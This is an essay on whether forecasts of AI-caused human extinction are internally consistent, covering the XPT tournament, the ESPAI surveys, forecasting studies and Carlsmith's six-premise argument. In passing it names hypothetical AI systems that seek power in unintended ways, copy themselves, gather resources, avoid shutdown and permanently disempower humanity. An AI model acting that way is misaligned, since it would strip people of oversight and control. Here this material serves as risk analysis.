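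Adding up the probabilities for each cause would have been a weak check in the XPT anyway, because the main tournament didn't ask about extinction from pathogens. Its funders worried that discussing the subject might spread dangerous information.

Another reply is that AI might be only a contributing cause. A respondent might give a high figure for AI because they blame it for, say, a nuclear war that began with a dispute over computer chips. They can count the war this way, but it also has to go into the total. However broadly the respondent assigns blame to AI, every extinction they blame on it also belongs in the answer for all causes.

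The respondent has a better defence if they interpreted the date differently in the two questions. If AI systems took control of the world's farmland in 2095 and the last people starved in 2110, someone might say that AI had "caused extinction by 2100", since by then nobody could prevent it, but leave this case out of the total risk because people would still be alive in 2100. The AI event is then no longer contained in the all-cause event. The XPT's wording makes this reading difficult, though, because its questions were about the population falling below 5,000 by the date.

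The two questions may also define the outcome differently. A Metaculus question by a user called lbiii, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), has the same threshold as the XPT and stood at 2% with 76 forecasters. Someone who agrees with that 2% could coherently give 1% to extinction from all causes if the second question requires that nobody is left alive. Comparing a person's "p(doom)" with their probability of extinction raises the same problem. Many people count permanent loss of control to AI as doom even if everyone survives, so they can have a 20% p(doom) and a 10% probability of extinction.

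Finally, the respondent may have taken "all causes" to mean "all *other* causes", an easy mistake after a series of questions about AI, nuclear war and asteroids. The 10% and 5% would then be consistent, and the respondent's actual total would be 15%.

The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether a respondent read "all causes" as "all other causes". If they did, their supposed total should be at least as high as their figure for nuclear war, but a respondent who understood the question and chose too low a number could easily pass this check as well. It would be better to ask separately for the probability of extinction from causes other than AI, or to ask how likely humanity is to survive. A respondent who answers 85% to the survival question has probably misread "all causes", whereas one who answers 95% meant 5% as the total and has contradicted themselves. In the XPT, the written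 explanations might settle some cases without further questions.

Misreadings aside, people who attribute nearly all of the danger to AI are the most likely to give AI the higher probability by accident, because their two answers are so close together.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The subset rule also applies to severity, so extinction cannot be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%, both well above their figures for extinction.

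Humanity could not die out by 2100 without losing at least 10% of its members in some five-year period. A population of 8 billion that lost no more than 10% in each five-year period, and had no births at all, would still number about 1.5 billion after 80 years. AI also could not cause extinction by 2100 merely by stopping people from having children, because many millions of today's children would still be alive. Anyone who accepts the XPT's definitions must therefore give catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction.

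Together, the rules for causes and for severity connect four of the tournament's questions. These are the superforecasters' medians by 2100:

| | AI | All causes |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 9% |

If a person's answers are coherent, the numbers in such a table never fall from left to right or from top to bottom. But either a catastrophe from AI or extinction from all causes can have the higher number, since each can happen without the other. AI might kill a billion people and leave the rest alive, or an engineered virus might kill everyone without AI being involved. So a person can coherently give a higher number for AI than for all causes, such as 2% for a catastrophe from AI and 1% for extinction from all causes.

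There also seems to be no count of participants who broke the rule for severity. Checking both rules together would help locate some of the mistakes. Suppose a participant gives 5% for extinction from AI, 1% for extinction from all causes, 8% for a catastrophe from AI and 12% for a catastrophe from all causes. Only the first two numbers conflict, and the participant could fix this either by raising the 1% to at least 5% or by lowering the 5% to 1% or less. If the same person had given 3% for a catastrophe from AI, the 5% would break both rules, and lowering it to 1% would fix both violations. The 5% would then be more likely to be the mistake, though the participant might still prefer to keep it and raise the 1% and the 3%.

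## A higher risk by an earlier date than by a later one

A respondent who gives a 5% probability of extinction from AI by 2050 and a 3% probability by 2100 has broken the horizon rule, provided that both numbers count from today. The probability by 2100 is the probability by 2050 plus the probability that extinction happens in each later year, so it can't be lower than 5%, even if AI becomes much safer after 2050 because people have learned to control it.

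Let h₁ be the probability that AI causes extinction in the first year from now. Let h₂ be the probability that it does so in the second year, supposing that it did not in the first, and so on. The probability that AI causes no extinction in the first two years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), and each further year adds another factor. So

P(extinction from AI within T years) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

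Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by another one can't increase the product. The probability of extinction therefore can't go down as T increases.

A yearly risk of 0.2%, for example, adds up to 4.9% after 25 years and 13.9% after 75. If the yearly risk drops to 0.02% after the first 25 years, the 75-year total is only 5.8%. If it drops to zero, the total stays at 4.9%. Optimism about the second half of the century can therefore make the total level off, but it can't make it fall. A drop from 5% by 2050 to 3% by 2100 would require futures in which AI had wiped out humanity by 2050 but had not done so by 2100.

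### What the second number might mean

The respondent may have meant the 3% to cover only the years between 2050 and 2100. The two answers would then be consistent, and the probability of extinction by 2100 would be 5% + 3% = 8%.

The respondent may instead have estimated the chance of extinction after 2050 assuming that humanity survives until then. The 3% then applies only to the 95% of futures without an earlier extinction (ignoring causes other than AI), and the total is 5% + 0.95 × 3% = 7.85%. This is close to the 8% from simply adding the two answers, but the gap is larger when the answers are higher. Someone who answers 60% for 2050 and 50% for 2100 can't mean two separate shares of all futures, since these would add up to 110%. If the 50% assumes survival to 2050, the total is 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, which is possible.

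The wording probably affects how easily people misread the questions this way. "By 2100" should cover everything from now until then, but someone who has just answered for 2050 may think the next question covers only the years after 2050. "Within the next 100 years" is a bit safer, because the period clearly starts now. Even so, a list such as "within 10 years, within 20 years, within 50 years" can look like three separate periods, each needing its own probability.

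"In" is the most ambiguous of the three. "In the next 50 years" covers a period, whereas "in 50 years" can refer to the state of things at the end of that period. "In 2100" can mean that calendar year alone, so a person can coherently give a 0.2% chance to extinction during 2050 and a 0.05% chance to extinction during 2100.

A person can also consistently give a lower probability for a later date if the question asks how things will stand on each date and the outcome is reversible. For example, AI systems might control most governments in 2050 but lose that control by 2100. Extinction isn't reversible, so the 5% and 3% contradict each other even on this reading.

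### Three dates in the XPT

The XPT asked each participant for the probability of extinction from AI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.0001% for 2030 to 0.38% for 2100, but a rising median doesn't show that every superforecaster's probabilities rose.

The only evidence about individuals seems to be anecdotal. The participant who recalled forecasters giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050 was complaining in a blog comment about a "shocking number" of very poor answers. The participant didn't say how many people had done this or whether the event involved AI. Another participant, who thought they had been on a different team, remembered equally baffling answers but didn't describe any. Nobody appears to have published a count of date reversals in the tournament's forecasts.

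Such a count would miss many people who misread the question, because the XPT's periods get longer. Suppose a forecaster in late 2022 believes in a steady risk of 0.1% a year and reads the three questions as being about separate periods: up to 2030, from 2030 to 2050, and from 2050 to 2100. These last roughly 8, 20 and 50 years, so the forecaster answers about 0.8%, 2% and 5%. The forecaster's view actually implies 0.8%, 2.8% and 7.5% by those dates, but the count would not catch the mistake because the answers given still rise. This misreading produces a lower answer for a later date only if the forecaster thinks the danger is concentrated in the early years.

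### Three points on a timeline in ESPAI

ESPAI provides counts, though for questions about AI progress and not about catastrophe. It asked researchers when AI would be able to do things such as fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For the every-task milestone, the last figure was 40 years, a mistake from an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for comparison.) The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

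People can contradict themselves in either format. In the second, for example, someone might give 30 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, which puts the probability at 50% after 20 years but only 10% after 30.

Grace and colleagues removed answers in which the probability fell over time, which they call "logically impossible", and report how many there were:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
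| Respondents | 711 | 2,752 |
| Respondents with at least one falling answer | 38 (5.3%) | 206 (7.5%) |
| Answers (three points each) | 5,218 | 17,793 |
| Falling answers | 92 (1.8%) | 555 (3.1%) |

Elsewhere, the same paper gives 196 people for 2023, as Grace and colleagues did in their January 2024 preprint. The difference is unexplained, but it barely affects the rate.

The counts combine both formats. If nearly all of the 206 people were in the half that gave probabilities for fixed years, the rate in that half would be close to 15%.

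Fewer people gave falling answers than would be expected from random slips. In 2023 the average respondent answered six or seven of these questions. If every answer had had an independent 3.1% chance of being a slip, about 18% of respondents would have made at least one. Only 7.5% gave a falling answer, and they gave an average of 2.7 each. In 2022 the share was 5.3%, compared with the roughly 12% that independent slips would have produced. So it looks as if a small group either misunderstood the format or answered carelessly throughout.

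Some of them may have been thinking of separate periods. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed a further 117 answers, from 67 people, because the three probabilities in each added up to 100% and the same person had given a falling answer elsewhere. They took this as a sign of "a continued misunderstanding" but did not say what these people had misunderstood. A plausible guess is that these respondents were dividing 100% among three periods. Someone who does this and answers 50%, 30% and 20% is making a coherent forecast in the wrong format. They think that AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within 10 years, an 80% chance within 20 and a 100% chance within 50.

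Someone who reads the question correctly can give answers that sum to 100%, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, which is presumably why the researchers removed such answers only from people who had also given falling ones. But someone who thinks in separate periods and answers 10%, 20% and 40% passes both checks, even though they mean cumulative risks of 10%, 30% and 70%. More people could therefore have misread the dates than gave falling answers.

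The survey software accepted answers in which the probability fell at later dates, since the researchers had to remove them afterwards. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, notes that respondents typed numbers into text fields. The form was stricter for the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes of advanced AI, where, according to Grace and colleagues, nobody could give an invalid answer.

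These counts are weak evidence of how many of the same researchers would give a higher probability of extinction by an earlier date than by a later one. Someone who misreads a list of dates for laundry-folding would probably misread it for extinction too. But when a milestone seems close, most of the probability falls in the first few years, so people who answer for each period separately can easily give falling numbers. Many people expect little risk of extinction in the next decade, so the same misreading would often not produce falling numbers and would go unnoticed.

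### Why the published curves never fall

ESPAI's best-known results are smooth curves that show the probability of a milestone rising over the years. Grace and colleagues made them by fitting a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points and then averaging the fitted curves.

A gamma curve, like any curve of cumulative probability, can't fall. Fitting one to the answers 50%, 30% and 20% would have produced a coherent forecast that the respondent never gave. The researchers avoided this by removing falling answers first, but that also means nobody can look for reversals in the published curves.

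The fitting can also alter coherent answers. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. In an extreme example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This reduced the chance of the milestone taking longer from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. Respondents never saw their curves, so this person couldn't object. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the average over all respondents hardly changed, so the problem mostly concerns what the curves imply about individuals.

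A gamma curve also approaches 100% in the long run, which doesn't fit the view that AI may never reach a milestone. In 2023, when respondents wrote "never" in place of a number of years, the researchers entered 100 million years. Assuming that the probability approaches 100% does little harm if nearly everyone expects the milestone eventually. A gamma curve would be a poor choice for extinction, because the curve for a respondent who sees a 5% risk this century and none afterwards should level off at 5%.

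### Extinction within 100 years, and at any time

ESPAI did not ask anyone for the probability of extinction at several dates. The closest it came was two 2023 questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, one with the words "within the next 100 years" and one without any date. The undated question in effect covers all future dates, so a person who answered 10% for the next 100 years and 5% without a date would break the horizon rule.

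No respondent could have given ESPAI's dated question a higher number than its undated one, because the survey randomly gave the two versions to different people. The dated version had the slightly lower mean, as the rule requires. But some of the people who got it might still have given the undated version a lower number if asked both, perhaps because the mention of 100 years made them think of dangers they would otherwise have overlooked.

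### The same number for every date

A person who answers 5% for 2030, 5% for 2050 and 5% for 2100 follows the horizon rule, which requires only that the probability not fall for later dates. But these answers imply that the yearly risk is zero after 2030, so if AI hasn't caused extinction by then, it won't by 2100.

Taken literally, that is a strong claim, but rounding can explain it too. If the probability is 5% by 2050 and the yearly risk afterwards is 0.005%, the total by 2100 is about 5.2%, which rounds to 5%.

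Answers for different dates must sometimes be equal to be coherent. Anyone who is certain that AI will reach a milestone within 20 years must also give 100% for 50 years, and anyone who gives 0% for the latest date must give 0% for all the earlier ones. Adamczewski's figures suggest that answers of 0% for every date are common on the question of when machines will be able to do every human *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. At least 15% of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance within 50 years at 0%, so unless they gave a later date a lower probability than an earlier one, they answered 0% for all three dates.

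Equal answers above zero can also reflect a considered view about AI risk. Someone might think that companies will build the first AI systems to surpass humans before 2050, and that these systems will either kill everyone quickly or never do so. This person could reasonably give the same number, such as 5%, for 2050 and 2100. But if they expect the systems to arrive in the 2040s, answering 5% for 2030 as well would conflict with that belief, even though the three answers are coherent with each other.

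## Conditional answers that do not fit the unconditional answer

Someone who thinks highly capable AI may never arrive has to allow for that when estimating the risk of extinction. Let C again be the event that companies build AI that outperforms people at most work by 2070, and U the event that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Suppose a respondent puts the probability of C at 40%, the probability of U given C at 20%, and the probability of U overall at 5%.

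These answers are incoherent, because 20% of 40% is already 8%, even if AI never causes extinction without C. In general,

P(U) ≥ P(C)P(U|C).

If the respondent doesn't estimate P(U|not C), any direct estimate of P(U) from 8% to 68% is coherent with their other answers. If they put P(U|not C) at 1%, P(U) must be 8.6% by the law of total probability.

The direct estimate must be a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, here 1% and 20%, so it can't be below 1% or above 20%. If assuming C raises a person's estimate, then assuming that C doesn't happen must lower it. A person who says they would be more worried than they are now whether or not C happened is therefore contradicting themselves.

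The respondent could keep the 5% and the 1% by lowering either the 20% to 11% or the chance of C from 40% to about 21%.

Dividing both sides of the inequality by P(C) and P(U) gives a limit on how much an assumption can raise an estimate:

P(U|C) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(C).

Conditioning on C can raise the estimate by a factor of at most 2.5 if C has a 40% chance, but by a factor of up to 100 if C has a 1% chance.

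### A fourfold rise in the XPT

In a summary of the XPT's AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Advanced AI meant artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) or transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution). A single person whose estimate rises fourfold can give such AI at most a 25% probability of arriving by 2070. One reader wondered how the participants could possibly expect it to take so long.

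The rise was from 0.225% to 1%. The 0.225% is lower than the superforecasters' main forecast of 0.38% because it comes from a different survey. Measured from 0.38%, the rise would be 2.6-fold, and the probability of advanced AI could be as high as 38%. An analyst should therefore compare a conditional answer with the direct estimate from the same survey.

Whether a superforecaster would plausibly give advanced AI a 25% chance depends heavily on what counts as advanced AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported forecasts from eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. They forecast the chance of "transformative economic growth" by 2070, which requires world output in some year to be more than 15% above its previous peak. Their median forecast was 2% and their highest was 11.2%. Both are well below 25%, so someone who shared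 these forecasts and took the XPT's condition to mean growth like that could quadruple their estimate without contradicting themselves.

The same sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would be developed by 2100. For someone who gives 90%, assuming that such AI arrives can raise the estimate by at most about a ninth. The XPT's condition had an earlier date. A person could coherently give 25% for 2070 and 90% for 2100, but only if they expected most of the progress to come in the last 30 years of the century.

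Even a timeline forecast by the XPT superforecasters themselves, with exactly the right date and definition, couldn't show from its median that any of them was incoherent. These three imaginary people have a fourfold rise in their medians and a median of 80% for advanced AI:

| | Advanced AI by 2070 | Extinction from AI | Extinction, assuming advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10% | 0.25% | 1% |
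| Person 2 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.22% |
| Person 3 | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Median | 80% | 0.25% | 1% |

All three people are coherent, but one person who gave their median answers would not be. An 80% chance of advanced AI multiplied by a 1% risk if it is developed gives 0.8%, more than three times the median direct estimate. The fourfold rise from the direct to the conditional estimate comes from the first person, who thinks advanced AI unlikely. The 80% comes from the other two, whose estimates hardly change when they assume advanced AI.

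If the same people gave both answers about extinction, and the median answer conditional on advanced AI is four times the unconditional median, then at least one person's conditional answer is at least four times their unconditional one. To be consistent, that person must give advanced AI a probability of 25% or less. Everyone else could be nearly certain that it will arrive.

### Three answers and a calculated fourth

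The eleven sceptics took part in an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The other eleven participants were experts concerned about AI risk, and the two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% by the end of the project and the concerned group's was 20%.

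Participants looked for *cruxes*, events (mostly by 2030) that would change their estimates of this risk. For each possible crux, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of a catastrophe, the probability of the crux, and the probability of a catastrophe if the crux happened. They calculated the probability of a catastrophe without the crux from the other three:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C)P(U|C)) / P(not C).

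This calculation gives whatever number makes the four probabilities fit together, so it reveals a mismatch only when that number is impossible. For the respondent who answered 40%, 20% and 5%, the result is minus 5%, which can't be a probability. If the direct estimate had been 10% instead of 5%, the result would have been about 3.3%, and no mismatch would have shown. But if the researchers had also asked for the fourth probability and the respondent had said 1%, the answers would have contradicted each other.

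The test based on three answers is also much easier for some people to pass than for others. Someone who gives a catastrophe 25% and a crux 20% can't fall below the minimum, because even if the crux made catastrophe certain, the minimum would be only 20%. Someone who gives the catastrophe 0.1% and the same crux 20% falls below the minimum if their probability of catastrophe given the crux exceeds 0.5%. A count of failures could therefore make sceptics look less coherent than worried people just because the test detects sceptics' inconsistencies more easily.

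When the calculated probability was negative, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participant to revise. They discarded 6 of 647 sets of answers because the participant declined or the new answers were still incoherent. They discarded another seven because the calculated probability was exactly 0% or 100%. Such answers are coherent, but the researchers thought they were mistakes. They imply, for example, that a catastrophe is impossible unless one particular crux happens.

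Four of the 13 discarded sets concerned a single question, about superforecasters changing their minds. Presumably each participant answered it once, so at least four of the 22 people had a set discarded. The published total doesn't show whether the six incoherent sets came from one person, six people, or some number in between.

Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 2% of sets after asking people to correct themselves. They consider this rate about right for people who know what they are doing and made "a few honest mistakes", but they don't report how many sets were incoherent at first. That figure would better measure how often skilled forecasters contradict themselves without help. The Forecasting Research Institute has released anonymised data and code for the project, so an analyst could recalculate each participant's missing probability, and could also recover the first answers if the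 files include them.

Some individual answers look contradictory but are consistent. A sceptic whom the report calls Kim put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02%, but would raise it 250-fold, to 5%, if an organisation that tests AI systems, such as METR, found that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Kim gave this finding only a 0.1% chance, so the overall risk must be at least 0.005% (5% of 0.1%), which is consistent with 0.02%. If Kim had given the finding a 1% chance, the sceptics' median, the minimum would have been 0.05% and the answers would have been incoherent.

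Another participant, Ume, put the risk of catastrophe at 60% but would have lowered it to 3% after the same finding. Ume thought people would hardly dare to run such a test on a dangerous system, so a system that showed these abilities would probably share human goals. Ume gave the finding a 6% chance, which implies a risk of about 63.6% without it, less than 4 percentage points above the original estimate. The large drop is consistent with the 60% only because the finding is unlikely. If Ume had given the finding a 50% chance, at least 48.5% of futures would be free of catastrophe, so the overall risk could not be 60%.

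One sceptic found a problem of this kind without any prompt from the researchers. On a call, this person said there was perhaps a 50% chance that they would change their forecast over the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that their forecast might already be too low, and decided to multiply it by ten. The reasoning is sound, because a person's current estimate should be the average of the estimates they would hold under each possible course of events, weighted by probability. If there is a 50% chance that the estimate will rise tenfold and a 50% chance that it will stay the same, the average is 5.5 times the current estimate. The sceptic could instead have kept the original forecast and decided that seven uneventful years would lower it.

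### The conditional-trees study

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used similar questions to find which events would be most informative about AI risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each branch shows how likely extinction would be if the events along it happened. To build these trees, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

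The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, without asking for reasons. The interviewee then thought of events by some earlier date, usually 2030, that would greatly change this probability and were at least 10% likely. They chose the best event and gave the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer then repeated this for later dates, by default 2050 and 2070. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

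The interviewers required each event to have a probability of at least 10% but didn't ask how likely it was. McCaslin and colleagues later wrote that they should have asked. With that minimum, an interviewee who started at 5% could coherently go as high as 50% after the first event. The limit is looser for later events, because the 10% could assume that the earlier event had already happened. Two events in a row might then have a joint probability of only 1%, which allows a hundredfold rise.

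On average, an event multiplied the interviewees' estimates by 1.89. This average excludes three events for which one interviewee gave "logically incoherent probabilities". McCaslin and colleagues don't report the numbers or which rule they broke. One known case among 24 people is weak evidence of how common such contradictions are, since most would have gone unnoticed without a probability for each event.

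### What eight superforecasters did with the questions

The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each, giving the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Two months later, the same eight spent about 20 minutes each on 13 of the questions. At the start of this second survey, they also gave a direct estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. The researchers did not ask in either round for the probability of extinction if the event did *not* happen, so they again had to calculate it.

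In the second round, the survey software checked whether each direct estimate was higher than P(C)P(U|C). If it wasn't, the software prompted the forecaster to revise, but only once per question. The researchers later contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent. It seems that forecasters couldn't change their direct estimate during the survey. If so, they could respond to the prompt and fix the contradiction only by lowering one of the other two numbers, even if they trusted the direct estimate least.

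Taken literally, the check was both too strict and too lenient. It would have rejected a direct estimate exactly equal to the minimum, although that estimate is coherent for someone who thinks that AI can't cause extinction unless C happens. It would also have accepted 60% for U, 50% for C and 3% for U given C, which together imply a 117% probability of extinction if C doesn't happen. The second flaw hardly mattered for superforecasters who put the risk below 1%, but it could have mattered more for the eleven concerned experts who took a shorter version of the same survey.

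McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters "often initially struggled" to give coherent conditional forecasts, in that the minimum was above the direct estimate. They give no count, so we don't know how many of the eight did this or how often. But all eight had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, in which the median sceptic did 80 hours of work. If people with that much practice often needed correcting, a rate of 2% after correction probably understates how easily such contradictions arise. The researchers say they find conditional questions hard themselves.

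The superforecasters' answers also varied between the two rounds. For events by 2030, the correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.37 for the probability of the event and only 0.2 for the probability of extinction if it happened. For events by 2050 or 2070, the correlations were 0.5 for the event and 0.92 for extinction if it happened. Some of the variation must come from the difference between one minute and 20 minutes, and the researchers had reworded a few of the questions. Still, an analyst who took P(C) from the first round and P(U|C) from the second could easily find contradictions between probabilities that nobody held at the same time.

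Here too, averages can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. Among the events by 2030, the one that raised the superforecasters' risk estimates most was AI systems preventing many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or accessing some other basic service. On average, they gave it a 16% chance and multiplied their risk estimates by 13.4 if it happened. One person could not consistently give both answers, because an event with a 16% chance can raise an estimate by a factor of at most 6.25.

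A single forecaster produced this result. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. These answers are coherent because the direct estimate of 0.1% is above the minimum of 0.05% (0.5% × 10%). If they had given the event a 2% chance, the minimum would have been 0.2% and the answers would have been incoherent. The other seven forecasters gave the event an average chance of 18%, and their estimates didn't change on average. So the high probability and the large rise came from different people, as in the imaginary group of three.

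A later survey, in early 2024, came closest to asking for all the relevant probabilities. Seven of the superforecasters considered four events, each of which could happen or not, giving 16 possible combinations. They gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction given that combination. Because the 16 combinations cover every possibility, these answers determine a single probability of extinction by the law of total probability. The researchers made sure that the probabilities of the combinations added up to 100% and showed each person the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied.

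Two of the seven had raised their direct estimates since the earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either news in the months between the surveys or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. They don't report how far each person's implied figure was from their direct estimate before any revision. That difference would be useful to know because this survey could reveal mismatches that a calculated P(U|not C) would hide.

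McCaslin and colleagues report a group figure of 0.94%, compared with an average of 0.25% in the earlier survey. The two increases can't explain the whole difference, because they would have raised the average to about 0.8% at most. The rest may come from averaging the probabilities of the combinations and the conditional probabilities of extinction separately before multiplying them, which can distort a group's figure even if each person's answers are coherent.

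### The condition left out of "p(doom)"

When people give a "p(doom)", they often don't say whether they are assuming that someone builds advanced AI. Suppose a person gives a p(doom) of 20%, and later puts extinction by 2100 at 8% from AI and 10% from all causes. These numbers can be coherent even if "doom" means extinction by 2100. The person may have given the 20% on the assumption that someone builds advanced AI, which they think is 40% likely, and they may see no risk from AI otherwise. The probability of extinction from AI is then 40% of 20%, or 8%. The 20% can exceed the 10% because only the 20% is conditional.

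For people who are nearly certain that advanced AI will arrive, the missing assumption makes little difference. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave a median probability of 88% that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Someone who agrees with this, puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees no risk without such AI would put the risk at 22.7% if such AI arrives. Most people would round both numbers to 20%.

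The gap can be much larger when the assumption is less likely. A sceptic might give AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance and transformative economic growth by 2070 a 2% chance, and think that AI could cause a catastrophe only in a world with such growth. Their estimate of the risk assuming that growth is then 6%, fifty times their unconditional estimate. They could truthfully state either number as their p(doom), and a reader who saw both in different places would probably conclude that they had changed their mind or contradicted themselves.

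Assumptions can also get lost when other people repeat a number. The 88% and the sceptics' 90% come from a survey in which Rosenberg and colleagues told participants to assume that nothing other than AI would wipe out humanity. Someone who answers 90% under that assumption, but thinks there is a 5% chance that something else will wipe out humanity before anyone develops such AI, should answer about 85% without it.

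To find out what a person means by p(doom), an interviewer could ask how likely it is that advanced AI is developed, how likely doom is if it is developed, and how likely doom is with no assumption. If the person gives the same answer to the last two questions but only 40% to the first, either they think doom is just as likely without advanced AI, or they are still assuming it will be developed when asked not to.

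The respondent who answered 40%, 20% and 5% would still be inconsistent if the 5% assumed C, because they had already given U 20% on that assumption. The 5% would make sense if they had meant it as the risk when C *doesn't* happen. Their direct estimate should then be 8% + 3% = 11%.

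## Step-by-step estimates that differ from the direct estimate

A forecaster who finds it hard to say how likely a catastrophe is can break it into steps and estimate those instead. For two steps, P(A and B) = P(A)P(B|A). Treating "A and B" as one event and adding a third step C gives P(A)P(B|A)P(C|A and B), and the same move works for any number of steps:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

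By the *chain rule*, the probability that all the steps occur is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones. If the steps end in the catastrophe, a consistent direct estimate of the catastrophe must be at least as high as this product, as with a single condition.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. He considered what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. He gave each of six premises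 a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
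| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 80% is the chance of strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, given that people can build them. It is not the chance that anyone tries to build AI agents. The remaining 20% mostly covers futures in which such systems are not very useful, for example because collections of specialised systems do the work.

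In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures unchanged, so multiplying them gives about half of his current total. The figures come from different dates, so they don't contradict each other. Changes of no more than 11 percentage points per premise would also be enough to close the gap. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about 14% of its value, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, nearly doubles the product, from 5.1% to 10%. Lowering the same five by 14% cuts the product to 2.4%.

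Carlsmith found the same instability in his own judgment. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and his high-end figures for the premises multiplied to about 40%.

He also tried a version with three premises, in case the number of premises was affecting the answer. He again gave 65% to the first, then 35% to the premise about difficulty, now without assuming strong incentives, and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. These multiply to 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. Strictly speaking, 4.6% is too low, because the shorter version doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage. It therefore includes every future that the longer version describes and can't be less likely than 5.1%. But all his figures are multiples of 5%, and 23% in place of 20% would remove the conflict.

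### What a gap can mean

The six premises describe one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions others, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or releasing one by accident. He would add "a percentage point or two" to the product for such cases. A direct estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI can therefore be higher than the product without contradicting it.

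Someone who accepts Carlsmith's six figures but directly estimates a 3% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 has contradicted themselves, since the direct estimate has to include the 5.1% that the six figures multiply to. Giving 3% for the same catastrophe by 2100 would also be a contradiction, but giving 3% for an earlier date, or for the narrower outcome of extinction, would not.

A direct estimate can coherently exceed the step-by-step estimate, but the gap implies a risk in futures where a premise fails. Suppose someone accepts the 5.1% and gives a direct estimate of 20%. The other 14.9 points must come from the 94.9% of futures in which at least one premise fails, so the risk in those futures is about 16%. Learning that a premise was false would therefore hardly reassure this person. Carlsmith writes that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" in that case, which fits the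 one or two points he adds to the 5.1% but would not fit a direct estimate of 20%.

If the direct question is only about futures in which all six premises are true, other routes don't count, and the direct and step-by-step figures must be equal. Open Philanthropy asked for the overall probability this way in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form it sent to reviewers of a draft of Carlsmith's report.

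### The invited reviewers

A table published with Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists the answers of twelve reviewers, among them philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Nine gave a single figure for every premise. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduced the argument to three. Multiplying each person's answers gives the middle column here:

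| Reviewer | Product of their answers | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 0.405% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
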